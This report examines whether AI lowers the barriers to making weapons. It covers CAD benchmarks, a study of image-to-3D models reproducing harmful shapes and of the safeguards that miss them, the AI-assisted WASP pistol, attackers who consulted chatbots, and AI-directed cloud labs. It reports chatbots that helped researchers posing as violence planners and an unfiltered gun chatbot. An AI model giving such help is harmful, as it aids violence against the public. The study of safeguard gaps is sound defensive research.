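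Moving parts were harder still. The models were given two components and had to choose the surfaces that meet, the type of joint and its exact position. The joint then had to move correctly in a simulation. The best model succeeded on 19 of 120 pairs. It often found roughly the right area but got the joint wrong.

Newer models are far better at answering standard questions about mechanisms than at analysis and design. *MechBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on platforms supported and moved by several jointed legs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96 out of 100 on standard questions, but 60 on analysis and design tasks that a program checked. On one set of 214 problems, it always worked out how many ways the platform could move, but described the exact motion correctly in only 23.8%. On a further 35 problems, no model passed the checks on the platform's full path. These machines are much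 harder than a hinge or a sliding drawer. Mechanics scores are still rising with newer and larger models, according to *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), so these results may not hold for long.

Few studies involve printing anything. *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (Du, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) is an exception, using harmless parts and requests written the way a beginner would write them. The researchers started from existing files and asked AI how to print each part for its intended use. One small language model chose a suitable material 37.5% of the time on its own, and 90% of the time when given measurements of the part and a structured store of knowledge about materials. With the full system, 75% of 96 prints succeeded and 88.9% of the successful ones suited their purpose, so two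 in three attempts produced a usable part. Much of the improvement came from knowledge that experts had organised in advance, so the performance of a chat assistant alone is a poor guide to what a well-built tool can do.

Researchers have hardly tested whether AI-designed objects are safe to use. Dong and colleagues warn that passing their benchmark does not show that an object can bear a load or that people can use it safely. For example, a chair could pass every check and still collapse. Nobody has built even the benchmark's reference designs.

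### Harmful shapes from pictures

The main evidence on dangerous objects comes from *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026), which considers a user with an ordinary 3D printer and no CAD skills. The study covers three kinds of object: things that are dangerous as printed, parts or templates that could help someone make a restricted item, and realistic imitation weapons. The risk from these objects lies mainly in their visible shape, which is also what image-to-3D models reproduce best, so the results don't carry over to devices that depend on hidden mechanisms, electronics or chemistry.

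The researchers collected 114 seed images and added altered versions, for a total of 1,057. They tested six image-to-3D models, four open and two commercial. Two AI models then compared pictures of each output with the original image and scored, from 1 to 5, how well it preserved the features that make the object risky. A score of 1 or 2 means those features are mostly or entirely lost. A 3 means the overall shape and proportions are right but fine details are blurred, and a 4 or 5 means the risky features are clearly present.

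On the seed images, the six models averaged between 2.86 and 3.36. Using the higher of the two AI scores for each output, the averages range from 3.12 to 3.66. Liu and colleagues conclude that current models can effectively reconstruct harmful shapes, but an average near 3 supports a more modest claim, because on their scale it describes an object with the right outline and imprecise details. That may be enough for an imitation weapon, but it usually isn't for a part that has to fit something else.

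Five people also rated 240 of the outputs, and their ratings agreed moderately with the AI scores. Both the people and the AI judged visible features, so neither could measure a part's strength or how it would behave in use. Trellis, whose copies of everyday objects often had several flaws in the other study, had the lowest average score of the six models tested here. The two studies are compatible, since experts in the other study looked for faults that would spoil the object, while the scores here measure how much of the risky shape survived.

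More capable models scored higher, which suggests that progress in ordinary 3D modelling also improves harmful outputs. The best open model was statistically tied with the best commercial service. Scores often stayed about as high when the researchers altered the images, and only some kinds of alteration clearly lowered them.

The commercial services' moderation flagged only three requests (0.28%), none of which was an original seed image. The researchers reported their findings to the companies in January 2026 and had not received a response when they submitted the paper.

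The researchers also printed ten objects on a consumer machine. Some did at least part of what the real item does, while others were too weak. The law restricted what the team could test. They chose the ten from the highest-scoring outputs of a single commercial service, so the prints show what the best outputs can do but give no success rate. The researchers say they aimed to show that the risk exists, and they do not claim that every output works. This laboratory test also does not show whether anyone has tried to make a real weapon this way.

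### What safeguards catch, and what they block

Liu and colleagues then tested safeguards that act before the picture reaches the model, inside the model, and after the model produces a shape.

Four off-the-shelf image filters caught between 0% and 27.3% of the harmful inputs. Their developers built them mainly to detect things like sexual or violent images, and a plain photograph of a dangerous object is neither. A filter that the researchers trained for this task caught 87%, but it also wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless look-alikes, such as toy guns.

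The second safeguard was to retrain the model to return a plain cube whenever it received a harmful picture. This worked on one model, but only after a period in which its ordinary outputs became much worse. On Trellis and its successor, which build shapes from a grid, the researchers found no setting that improved safety without damaging harmless results. This gap is serious because the successor is the best open model in the study. A company can put filters around a model it runs on its own servers, but people who download an open model choose which filters to use, so only a change inside the model comes with the download.

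Filters that check the finished shape did fairly well overall, but the best of them correctly classified only 67.3% of the harmless look-alikes. A toy gun and a real one can have nearly the same geometry and differ in ways that can't be seen from the shape.

The image filter alone let through about 30% of the harmful shapes. Adding retraining reduced this to below 5%, and adding the last filter reduced it to below 1%. But the three safeguards together also blocked 11% of harmless cases, compared with about 4% for the image filter alone.

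Suppose a service receives 10,000 ordinary requests, for things like toys, figurines and spare parts, and ten harmful ones, a number chosen only for illustration. All three safeguards together would stop nearly all the harmful requests but also block 11% of the ordinary ones, or 1,100, so about 99% of the requests they block would be harmless. The image filter alone would stop seven harmful requests and wrongly block about 400 ordinary ones. Adding the other two safeguards would therefore stop roughly three more harmful requests and wrongly block about 700 more ordinary ones.

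The real number of mistakes is probably lower than 1,100, because the harmless cases in this test seem to have been look-alikes, which are the hardest to tell apart from prohibited requests. If one ordinary request in 20 were a look-alike and the safeguards blocked none of the others, the 10,000 requests would produce 55 mistakes. A company might have staff review 55 complaints, but 1,100 would put it under pressure to loosen the filter. Which figure is closer depends on what customers ask for, and the study has no data on that. The same calculation applies to software inside the printer that blocks prohibited objects.

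### What file-sharing sites already offer

People can also look for a ready-made file. Liu and colleagues searched three large file-sharing sites for 83 of their seed objects. They found something broadly similar for 71 (85.5%), including a precise match for 35 (42.2%), and nothing close for the other 12. Image-to-3D adds little for the 35 objects with a precise match, since a person could have downloaded the shape.

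The researchers argue that image-to-3D frees people from depending on what others upload. This is true for unusual or customised objects, which the sites mostly lacked. But a determined person could probably find more than the search did, because it covered only mainstream sites, some of which restrict weapon-related content. Gun designs in particular are available in many other places online.

A matching shape is also less useful than a design that people have already built and corrected. An AI model working from a photograph supplies only the shape, so the user has to make the object to find the design's faults.

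## Has AI already helped anyone make a weapon?

AI has helped someone make a weapon in at least one case. In October 2026 Cody Wilson, whose group Defense Distributed published the Liberator, fired a 3D-printed pistol that his AI system had helped design. He called it the first AI-made gun. The other known cases mostly involve attackers and plotters who consulted chatbots, often about explosives, and it is rarely clear that the answers made any difference.

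### The WASP pistol

Defense Distributed released GatGPT, a chatbot that would talk about guns, in September 2023. On The Weekly Reload Podcast's *A New AI Promises to Help You Build a Gun* (2023), Wilson said he also wanted it to be an alternative to the big technology companies' search and advertising businesses, and objected to what he called the censorship of ChatGPT. An automated entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *Defense Distributed Launches 'GatGPT', an Unfiltered Firearms-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023), noted that the chatbot lacked standard safety filters but recorded no harm from it.

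Three years later, GatGPT also does design work. Landymore (2026), in *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds*, reports that Wilson's group trained it on DEFCAD, an online library of gun files that Wilson launched. The library reportedly contains millions of guns and gun parts, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 1,000 different gun design files that Schaufelbühl and colleagues found online. The larger number may come from counting every component and version separately, or it may be wrong.

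A journalist from The Verge, a technology news site, watched Wilson test the pistol, which he calls the WASP, in Austin, Texas. All other outlets' accounts are based on that journalist's report. *Американец распечатал на 3D-принтере стреляющий пистолет, созданный нейросетью* (2026), from the Russian news site Life.ru, describes the test in some detail. The WASP fires one shot at a time. It misfired on the first attempt, so Wilson checked it and tried again. The second and third attempts worked, though the third went above the target.

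So the gun can fire, but three attempts are too few to show much about how reliable it is. If each attempt is independent, two successes out of three are statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 99%. The test also can't show how many shots the gun would survive, which was the Liberator's main weakness.

The design looks odd. According to Hawking (2026), in *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'*, a firearms historian told The Verge that the AI seemed to have started a trigger guard and never finished it, leaving the trigger exposed for no apparent reason. The grip also appears to be upside down. AI-designed versions of ordinary objects have similar faults.

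They are also a small clue to how the gun was designed. An experienced designer tidying up the AI's work would probably have finished the guard, so people seem to have left at least some of the outside as the AI designed it. It is unclear from the accounts of the test whether they also left the parts that make the gun fire unchanged.

People did some of the work. Life.ru reports that Wilson's team asked GatGPT for a new design based on an existing model, and that a person approved the plan before the system helped with the details. The *CADEngBench* results on editing showed that starting from a working design is much easier than starting from nothing. The Verge thought the WASP closely resembled the Liberator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm*. An outward resemblance doesn't prove copying, because there are only so many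 ways to lay out a simple pistol. To find out how much of the design was new, someone would have to compare the WASP with the files GatGPT learned from.

The bigger unknown is whether a beginner could repeat what Wilson did, since he has worked on printed guns for more than 13 years. He could judge whether a plan was sensible, and he checked the gun after the misfire. A beginner would have had to do both without his experience. Still, Landymore suggests that GatGPT could let someone who knows nothing about guns design one, and Wilson says he made the WASP through ordinary conversation with the system.

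AI gave Wilson's team almost no uplift in the strict sense, because the same group had made a working single-shot pistol without it in 2013. GatGPT may have saved them time, but a firing test can't measure that. Beginners lack the team's experience, but even without AI, anyone willing to break the law can already download a tested design for a better gun than the WASP.

Wilson replies that his achievement is "an AI that can generate guns", not the pistol itself. Hawking reports that Wilson predicts constant exchanges between users and AI could make new designs appear much faster. The *PR-CAD* test gives this some support, since novices did far better when they could keep asking for changes. But someone still has to build and fire each new version, which GatGPT can't do. If AI produces drafts faster than volunteers can test them, untested drafts will pile up.

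Wilson regards access to firearms as a "fundamental human right" and wants people to have it even where their state forbids it. Justin Wagner, who runs law and policy at Everytown, told The Verge that Wilson "wants to lower the barrier to entry" so that anyone can own a gun, regardless of what a background check would show or whether the law allows it, which Wagner called dangerous. The two men largely agree about what GatGPT is for but disagree about whether everyone should have a gun. Neither has much reason to play down what the system can do, since Wilson is promoting it and Everytown is campaigning against it.

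### Five kinds of contribution

"He used ChatGPT" can describe very different kinds of help. An AI system may contribute:

- **Ideas**, by suggesting a weapon or a target, or by encouraging a plan the person already has.
- **Public information**, which the person could have found with a search engine.
- **Design work**, by producing the shape or plan of the weapon or one of its parts.
- **Troubleshooting**, by working out why an attempt failed and what to change.
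- **Nothing material**, where the person consulted AI but would have ended up with much the same weapon anyway.

A chatbot can provide uplift even when all its information is public. It gathers scattered facts and explains them at the reader's level, which may matter a good deal to someone who would otherwise have given up, but matters less to someone with training or a good manual. Troubleshooting deserves the most attention because it replaces the help that earlier makers of printed guns got from experienced friends or online volunteers.

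### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Seven other people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, and the sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States where someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

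The two statements are compatible, because the soldier got answers from ChatGPT that he could have found elsewhere. Those answers also don't seem to have made him a better bomb maker, since an ATF official said the device was less sophisticated than investigators would have expected from someone with his military experience.

The evidence is less clear for a bombing four months later, in May 2025, when a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed him and injured four others. The FBI said in a court filing that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. It also accused another man of supplying him with materials and running experiments with him beforehand. If that is true, the bomber had a human helper who could do far more than answer questions. The second man died in custody in June 2025, so no trial will test the FBI's account.

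The case closest to AI-assisted fabrication comes from India, where the National Investigation Agency has charged several people over the car bomb that exploded near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports 11 deaths but mistakenly gives the year as 2024. According to the charges, one of the accused was the "in-house engineer" for an al-Qaeda offshoot, consulted ChatGPT about building rockets, and then made and tested some. When the agency arrested him, it also accused him of modifying drones.

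If the charges are accurate, a plotter used AI while trying to build weapons and got as far as testing them, which is further than most of the other cases went. But the ChatGPT allegation concerns the rockets, not the car bomb that killed people. The charges also describe him as technically skilled and working for an organised group. To know what ChatGPT added, a court would have to learn what he could already do and whether he changed anything because of its answers, but prosecutors don't need to prove either to convict him.

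In November 2026 a court heard that AI had encouraged a "doomsday prepper" who made an explosive device, according to Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026). The police raid on his flat led to the evacuation of 80 properties. Encouragement could matter as much as information if it pushed a hesitant person to act. But a defendant may exaggerate such encouragement, hoping to shift some of the blame onto the AI.

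Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Florida Man Wants OpenAI to Stop New Models Until We Figure Out* (Novak, 2026) reports that the suit alleges ChatGPT was used in school shootings, among other harms. These are accusations by an opponent in court. Helping someone plan a shooting is also different from helping them make the gun, and only the second is relevant to fabrication.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes a developer who attached a rifle to a motorised mount and filmed it aiming and firing at walls as he spoke commands to ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off his access. This case belongs to none of the five groups because the AI interpreted the commands while the machine ran. It shows that a hobbyist can build a chatbot into a weapon, which is a separate problem from AI helping to make one.

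| Case | What the AI contributed | Basis for saying so |
|---|---|---|
| WASP pistol, 2026 | Design work, starting from an existing model | A journalist watched the firing test; the account of the design process comes from Wilson's team |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Public information, perhaps nothing material | Police and OpenAI agree that the attacker used ChatGPT |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Probably public information | FBI allegation that no trial will test |
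| Red Fort investigation, India | Information; any design work or troubleshooting is unknown | Criminal charges |
| "Doomsday prepper", 2026 | Ideas, in the form of encouragement | Statement made in court |
| Florida lawsuit, 2026 | Unclear | Claims in a civil suit |
| Rifle turret | None of the five; AI helped operate the weapon | Developer's own video |

The only case in which AI helped with design was a publicity event by people who were already experts. No case clearly involves AI helping with troubleshooting. No known public court record or official report describes an offender who had AI design a part and then printed or machined it.

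Tests of chatbots are more alarming. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as people planning violence. Perplexity's chatbot assisted them in 100% of its responses and Meta's in 97%, according to the security industry association ASIS International. These results show that a would-be attacker can often get an answer, but they don't show whether it is any better than a search result, and nobody in the test had to make anything.

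### How much the silence means

The simplest explanation for the short list is that offenders have had little use for AI design, because online communities already give people who want printed guns tested files and advice. This would also explain why chatbots turn up more often in bomb cases than in gun cases, since no comparable public community helps beginners with bombs.

But police could easily miss AI's role in a printed gun. In June 2026 a federal jury convicted an Illinois man who had made guns at home with a 3D printer and other ordinary tools. The case began when customs officers intercepted a package addressed to him, according to *Southern Illinois man convicted in federal case involving 3D-printed guns* (Parker, 2026). A jury can convict someone of making illegal guns without knowing who or what drew the parts, and nothing in a finished part shows whether AI drew it. Police can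 ask a company for a suspect's chat records, but the developer of an open-weight model has none.

As a rough calculation, suppose that only one in ten cases of AI-designed weapon parts would become public with the AI's role mentioned. If there had been N cases, the chance that none had surfaced would be 0.9 to the power of N. That chance stays above 5% for up to 28 cases, so that many could plausibly exist without any being known. If half of all cases would surface, the limit falls to four. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but at any plausible rate the record is evidence against hundreds of such cases and does little to rule out a handful.

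Evidence also becomes public late. Police raided the Illinois man's home in May 2024, more than two years before the verdict. In October 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *New From FBI Files*, on the conservative site RedState, that the man who shot at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024 had printed pistol parts beforehand. The shooting was one of the most closely examined crimes in recent American history, yet this detail took 27 months to reach the public. When the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced its case over printed gun parts for al-Qaeda, it included the usual reminder that a complaint is only an allegation. The evidence behind such a complaint may stay sealed until trial.

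Those delays are long compared with the age of the tools. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the *MUSE* test, came out only this autumn, and an offender who used it to design a part this year might not appear in a court record until 2028.

A bomber's use of ChatGPT is more newsworthy than the use of a search engine, so reporters and police have a reason to mention a chatbot even when it contributed nothing material. The public record therefore probably overstates how much chatbots have mattered to the attackers known to have used them, while missing some people whose use of AI never came to light.

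## Which barriers does AI lower, and which remain?

The worry that AI and 3D printing together could replace scarce skills predates ChatGPT. In *WMD Capabilities Enabled by Additive Manufacturing*, Daase and colleagues (2019) applied it to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that deliver them. They focused more on governments than on people with a printer at home, but in both cases the question is how much of the difficulty lies in work that software can do.

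### The 2019 warning

The team interviewed specialists at companies and national laboratories in the United States and Europe, and studied patents and technical papers. Its projections run to 2030, according to a summary in Domestic Preparedness.

Scientific American's *3-D Printers Could Help Spread Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes three risks of 3-D printing. A country that already builds missiles could print parts to develop or produce them faster. A country without a weapons programme could print the equipment to start one, leaving fewer suspicious purchases for inspectors to notice. The third risk was a "black swan", a weapon nobody had yet thought of. The team that identified these risks suggested that printing could enter the supply chain for weapons of mass destruction within ten years, by about 2029.

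They had in mind generative design, software that searches for shapes that meet an engineer's requirements. General Motors had used it to replace an eight-piece seat-belt bracket with a single printed part. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a physicist on the team, told Scientific American that the skill needed to develop equipment for nuclear weapons "might be taken out of the hands of a human".

Others were less worried. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who had studied printed small arms for the United Nations, called the threat plausible but not immediate. He said a printed weapon requires a digital design, a printer, material and human labour to finish it, and that generative design helped mainly with the design. Even there, engineers had guided the software in the successes people cited. Conant (2020), in *Additive manufacturing (AM) and WMD proliferation*, saw "little cause for alarm" because printed objects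 were limited in size and strength and more expensive than conventional ones.

### What has happened since

About three years of the forecast remain, and Suckau (2025), in *Additive Manufacturing in the Military Technology Sector*, finds that none of the extreme scenarios, such as printed weapons of mass destruction, has happened.

The first risk is the closest to coming true, though the evidence comes mostly from countries that are open about their printing. *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026) lists printed parts for missiles, aircraft, ships and engines. It also finds that militaries print parts far more than whole weapons, and that public sources show what printing can do but not how much anyone uses it. Suckau had the same problem because manufacturers advertise their printing but rarely say which parts they print. She takes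 this as a sign of slow adoption. Approval of a critical aircraft part takes about five years.

The second risk, that a country could use printing to make sanctioned goods at home, is still hypothetical. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen raise the possibility but don't describe a country that has done it.

According to *Do not try this at home!* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), improvised weapons increasingly supplement factory-made ones in war, crime and terrorism, and sometimes replace them. In a later publication, UNIDIR credits 3D printing with transforming the home production of small arms, which used to be largely a craft. The skill barrier to making guns therefore fell, but mostly before AI could have had much to do with it.

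The part of the warning about AI seems more plausible now than in 2019, because beginners can use text-to-CAD. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen expect AI to help at every stage of printing, including simulating a part before it is printed and monitoring the machine for defects. But the only AI-assisted gun on record, a pistol that Hawking and others reported in October 2026, came from people who already knew how to make one.

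### Why AI design may add little

Volunteers had largely solved the design problem for guns before language models could help. Suckau notes that printing a firearm still takes skill, experimentation and time. If people with a free, tested file still struggle, a tool that draws parts won't help them much, because they already have the design.

Grand-Clément and Reinertsen make the same point about military equipment. Someone who has the machine, the material and the file may still be unable to produce a usable part, because they also need to adapt the design, finish the object and check that it works. Even defence manufacturers are short of people who can do this for the more sophisticated kinds of printing.

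Checking printed parts is difficult to hand over to software. Suckau explains that thorough testing often destroys the part, so finding out what load a bracket will bear means breaking one. A simulation can narrow the range, but printed parts vary with the machine, the material and the settings, so the printed bracket may be weaker than the simulated one.

Access to machines may not have been the main obstacle either. *3D Printing Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, the trade blog Fabbaloo's response to coverage of the 2019 report, guessed that a typical city had ten times as many metal-cutting CNC machines capable of making guns as 3D printers. That ratio must be out of date now that China exports millions of printers in six months. But capable machines have been around for decades, and few owners have used them to make guns. The main reason is surely that most machinists never wanted to.

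Anyone making an illegal object must also avoid being noticed. Printing can help, and Veilleux-Lepage found that some right-wing extremists turned to printed guns because a legal purchase might have alerted the police. It is less clear that AI helps. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) point out in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that using AI may give the authorities advance warning or leave evidence.

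Glazzard and colleagues argue more broadly that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but gives them little that is new. They ask what a tool lets a particular user do, which is often less than the tool can do in principle. Terrorists prefer methods that are cheap, simple and reliable, and when they innovate they usually find a new use for something ordinary. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on unconventional weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed a serious ability to use them. Glazzard and colleagues also warn about "false affordance", where a tool seems to help but doesn't. A CAD file that looks right but has a hidden fault would be an example.

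Most of their evidence concerns propaganda, recruitment and reconnaissance, so it applies to fabrication only by analogy. It also concerns terrorists, who can use a knife or a car instead, whereas a teenager who wants a gun for its own sake has fewer substitutes.

### Why troubleshooting may matter more

A good reply is that AI can provide more useful help than a design file. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate export controls, covers both "technical data", such as design files, and "technical assistance", meaning skills passed on through instruction, training or consulting. The second category would hardly be needed if files were enough. A text-to-CAD tool supplies something like technical data, while an assistant that answers a series of questions about the object in front of the user comes closer to technical assistance.

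Suppose a beginner prints a wind-up toy car and its wheels jam. A manual lists a dozen possible causes, but an assistant can look at a photograph, pick the two most likely and suggest a check that tells them apart. The beginner reports the result and gets a narrower answer. The assistant has supplied some of the experience an expert would use to decide what to look at first, though the beginner still lacks an expert's manual skill.

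3D printing may make this kind of help more useful. Participants in a workshop reported by the Stanley Center (2019) expected printing to shift the tacit knowledge manufacturing requires, but not to eliminate it. Some of the skill moves from manual work to the design and the machine's settings, where AI can help most. This is probably the best reason to think the two technologies are more useful in combination than separately.

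A model cannot have learned from writing what nobody has yet worked out. People have cast metal for thousands of years and know how it behaves, but Suckau notes that they understand printed materials less well. To get useful help, the user also has to notice that something is wrong and describe it accurately, and beginners are bad at both.

Offenders do seek this sort of help from people. Dass describes four people in Greece, aged 19 and 20, who had a printed pistol frame and an unfinished rifle. Outsiders had taught them how to make guns. UNIDIR brought together more than 80 officials and researchers at a conference on improvised weapons to discuss how such knowledge spreads. But advice isn't always enough. The teenager in Singapore decided against printing even though a gun maker was advising him.

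Online volunteers already answer beginners' questions for free, so the uplift from an AI assistant is only its advantage over them. The assistant replies immediately at any hour, and the user doesn't have to win a stranger's trust. But a volunteer who has built the object can answer from experience where a model may only produce a guess.

The model's error rate therefore matters a good deal. Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?*, thought that relying on AI for information was as likely to make terrorists' work harder as easier. That view was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is much less convincing after the improvement on ordinary design tasks between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra. However, fewer errors do not help a beginner spot the remaining ones, and one confident mistake can waste days.

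For now, the troubleshooting argument rests more on theory than on evidence. No known weapon case clearly involves AI troubleshooting, and only uplift trials, which compare people who have AI with people who don't, could measure its effect.

### A model of the stages

Much of the disagreement comes down to which stage of the work is holding people back. Multiplying the chances of each stage, as with the bracket, can make this precise. Suppose that a beginner making the toy car has to get through five stages, with these invented chances:

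P(success) = 0.3 (design) × 0.8 (file preparation) × 0.7 (machine operation) × 0.4 (assembly) × 0.5 (testing) = 3.4%

So about one beginner in 30 ends up with a car that runs. The table shows what different kinds of help would do.

| Help available | Design | File preparation | Machine operation | Assembly | Testing | Working car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.4% |
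| AI design tool | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Ready-made file, no AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |
| AI troubleshooting only | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 7% |
| Good design and AI troubleshooting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 21% |

An AI design tool triples the beginner's chance of success, and so does a ready-made file. If someone has already shared a good toy car file, the right baseline is 10% and AI design help adds nothing, so all of AI's uplift, 11 percentage points, comes from troubleshooting. If no file exists, the baseline is 3.4%. Design help is then more valuable than troubleshooting, because it multiplies the chance of success by 3 while troubleshooting multiplies it by 2.1. With both, the uplift is about 18 points.

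The two sides can both be right, about different objects. AI help with design may or may not matter, depending on whether a tested file is already available. Whether troubleshooting matters depends on how often the later stages fail and whether words and pictures are enough to fix the problems.

In the model, AI help adds little at a stage that most people already pass. File preparation starts with a 0.8 chance of success, so even perfect help would raise the overall chance only from 3.4% to 4.2%.

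### Where the model fails

The formula works only if the stages are independent, and they are not. A person who is careful at the computer is probably careful with a screwdriver. Suppose there are two stages, and that half the beginners have a 0.9 chance at each while the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each stage is 0.5, so the formula gives a success rate of 25%. The actual rate is 41%, and nearly all the successes come from the careful half. Multiplying averages therefore underestimates the success rate and hides how a few people account for most of the successes.

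A fault can also pass from one stage to the next. A poor design makes assembly harder, so a good one helps at both stages. This favours the ready-made file over the AI draft, because someone has already built the car in the file, while the draft may contain a mistake that shows up only when two parts do not fit. The table gives both the same 10%, which is generous to the AI.

A more serious problem is that people try again, which makes up for much of the lack of AI help. If a beginner makes ten independent attempts at the car, the chance that at least one succeeds is 29% with no help, 65% with a good design and 91% with both a good design and troubleshooting.

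A beginner who can tell which stage went wrong will repeat only that one. Finishing the car would then take an average of about 10.5 tries across all stages with no help, 8.3 with a good design, and 6.9 with both kinds of help. Everyone who keeps going eventually finishes, and AI only shortens the work, which is close to what Glazzard and colleagues mean by efficiency without new capability. But this depends on troubleshooting to show which stage failed. Without that knowledge, a beginner may redesign a part that was fine and assemble it badly again.

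Each further attempt to make an illegal object takes time and gives someone another chance to notice. The figures for a single attempt may therefore be more realistic than the figures for ten.

Finally, a skilled hobbyist with a 0.95 chance of success at each stage makes a working car 77% of the time. Perfect design help would raise that to 81%. The beginner gains more percentage points than this even from the imperfect design tool in the table, but the hobbyist without AI is still far more likely to succeed than the beginner with it.

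### Firearms, drones and controlled parts

Good firearm designs already exist, so AI design adds little for a novice who can find the tested ones. Any uplift has to come from help with the rest of the work. Online communities already provide some of that help, so the people with the most to gain are novices who have the files but nobody to ask. Their guns would usually still be worse than factory-made ones. Skilled hobbyists need neither the design nor the advice, and states would gain almost nothing because they can buy guns or make them in factories.

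Anyone can buy a finished drone, so AI matters mainly to people who want one that shops don't sell. A hobbyist who can already build and fly a drone could use AI to try out more designs. Printing a whole drone is possible, but Suckau found no public reports of printed fixed-wing military drones getting beyond testing and experiments.

Users also accept more failures in drones than in crewed aircraft, where a broken part can kill the pilot. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen report that the US Department of Defense recently relaxed its requirements for printed drone components. In terms of the model, looser requirements make a part more likely to pass testing and an imperfect design more useful. This mostly benefits armed forces and organised groups, which can tolerate losing some drones.

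AI design could in principle add more for export-controlled parts than for firearms, because the original manufacturers are often reluctant to share their design files and there may be no tested file to download. But current tools often get the fine detail of ordinary machine parts wrong, and controlled parts tend to tolerate less error. The later stages are also much harder. If a novice had only a 1% chance of getting through all of them, raising the chance of a good design from 30% to 90% would triple overall success, as with the toy car, but only from 0.3% to 0.9%, so more than 99 attempts in 100 would still fail. A hobbyist would do better at the familiar stages but would probably lack the equipment to make or check the part.

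A state programme can keep trying for years, and AI could reduce the number of attempts it needs. AI could also ease the shortage of skilled designers that Grand-Clément and Reinertsen describe. A programme cut off from foreign suppliers might also accept parts that would never pass a five-year approval process. Of the three risks in the 2019 report, this reasoning most supports the first, that a country that already builds missiles learns to build them faster.

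## What changes when the machine belongs to someone else?

In the invented figures, the beginner making a toy car succeeded at both preparing the file and running the machine 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). A beginner who sends the design to a company skips both stages. If the company succeeds 95% of the time, the beginner's overall chance of success rises from 3.4% to 5.7%. The beginner still needs a good design and has to assemble and test the car.

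The company can also refuse the order, and it keeps a record. No company would refuse a toy car, but if the object were prohibited and the company refused just over 40% of such orders, the customer would do no better than with a printer at home. Even imperfect screening can therefore cancel the advantage of using a service. This doesn't hold for objects that a home machine can't make at all, because any accepted order is a gain for the customer.

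### How an order works

Xometry, an on-demand manufacturing service, needs little more than the customer's file to quote a price. According to its *Getting a Quote*, customers also declare whether US export rules restrict the part. If the customer declares no restriction, Xometry can send the work to any supplier in its global network, so the workshop that makes the part may have no contact with the customer.

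*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how customers usually run an experiment at a cloud lab. The customer first creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and a means of payment, then plans the experiment in the provider's software. The customer can send samples or use materials the lab stocks. Robots run the experiment, and many labs let the customer watch the data arrive and adjust the instructions. At the end, the customer gets a report and sometimes a physical product.

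Buying this kind of work became much easier in March 2026, when Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, opened its cloud lab to outside researchers through a web browser (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026). The lab has more than 70 instruments. Researchers describe an experiment in ordinary language, and an AI agent checks whether the lab can run it and quotes a price.

Software can place orders too. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists 12 services costing between $25 and $1,399 per item, with results in one to four weeks. Checking whether a protein can be produced costs $39, and for $25 the lab will reproduce a small picture in glowing bacteria. The interface returns a payment link once it has the order. These prices are far below the contracts of over $250,000 a year reported at another provider. The menu is fixed, and anyone who wants something else has to submit it to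 Ginkgo for assessment.

### How much AI agents do

AI was directing laboratory equipment before any of these services gave it access. Coscientist, a 2023 system, connected GPT-4 to document search, computer code and automated instruments. Its developers tested it on six tasks, including optimising a common family of chemical reactions, and described it as semi-autonomous. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of such agents, concludes that they can run parts of the research cycle in a limited setting but are not "an unattended general scientist".

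Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a much larger experiment by OpenAI and Ginkgo in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein without living cells, Ginkgo's robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six months the lab tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best one made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

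Ginkgo's staff did much of the work. They wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the materials, and loaded and unloaded the machines. GPT-5 could only choose mixtures within limits they had set. When it flagged that repeat measurements disagreed, staff changed some of the solutions and tested them by hand. The 40% cost saving comes from follow-up tests in small tubes, which staff also ran by hand. The same mixture produced far less protein in the robots' plates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the practical details still needed experienced operators.

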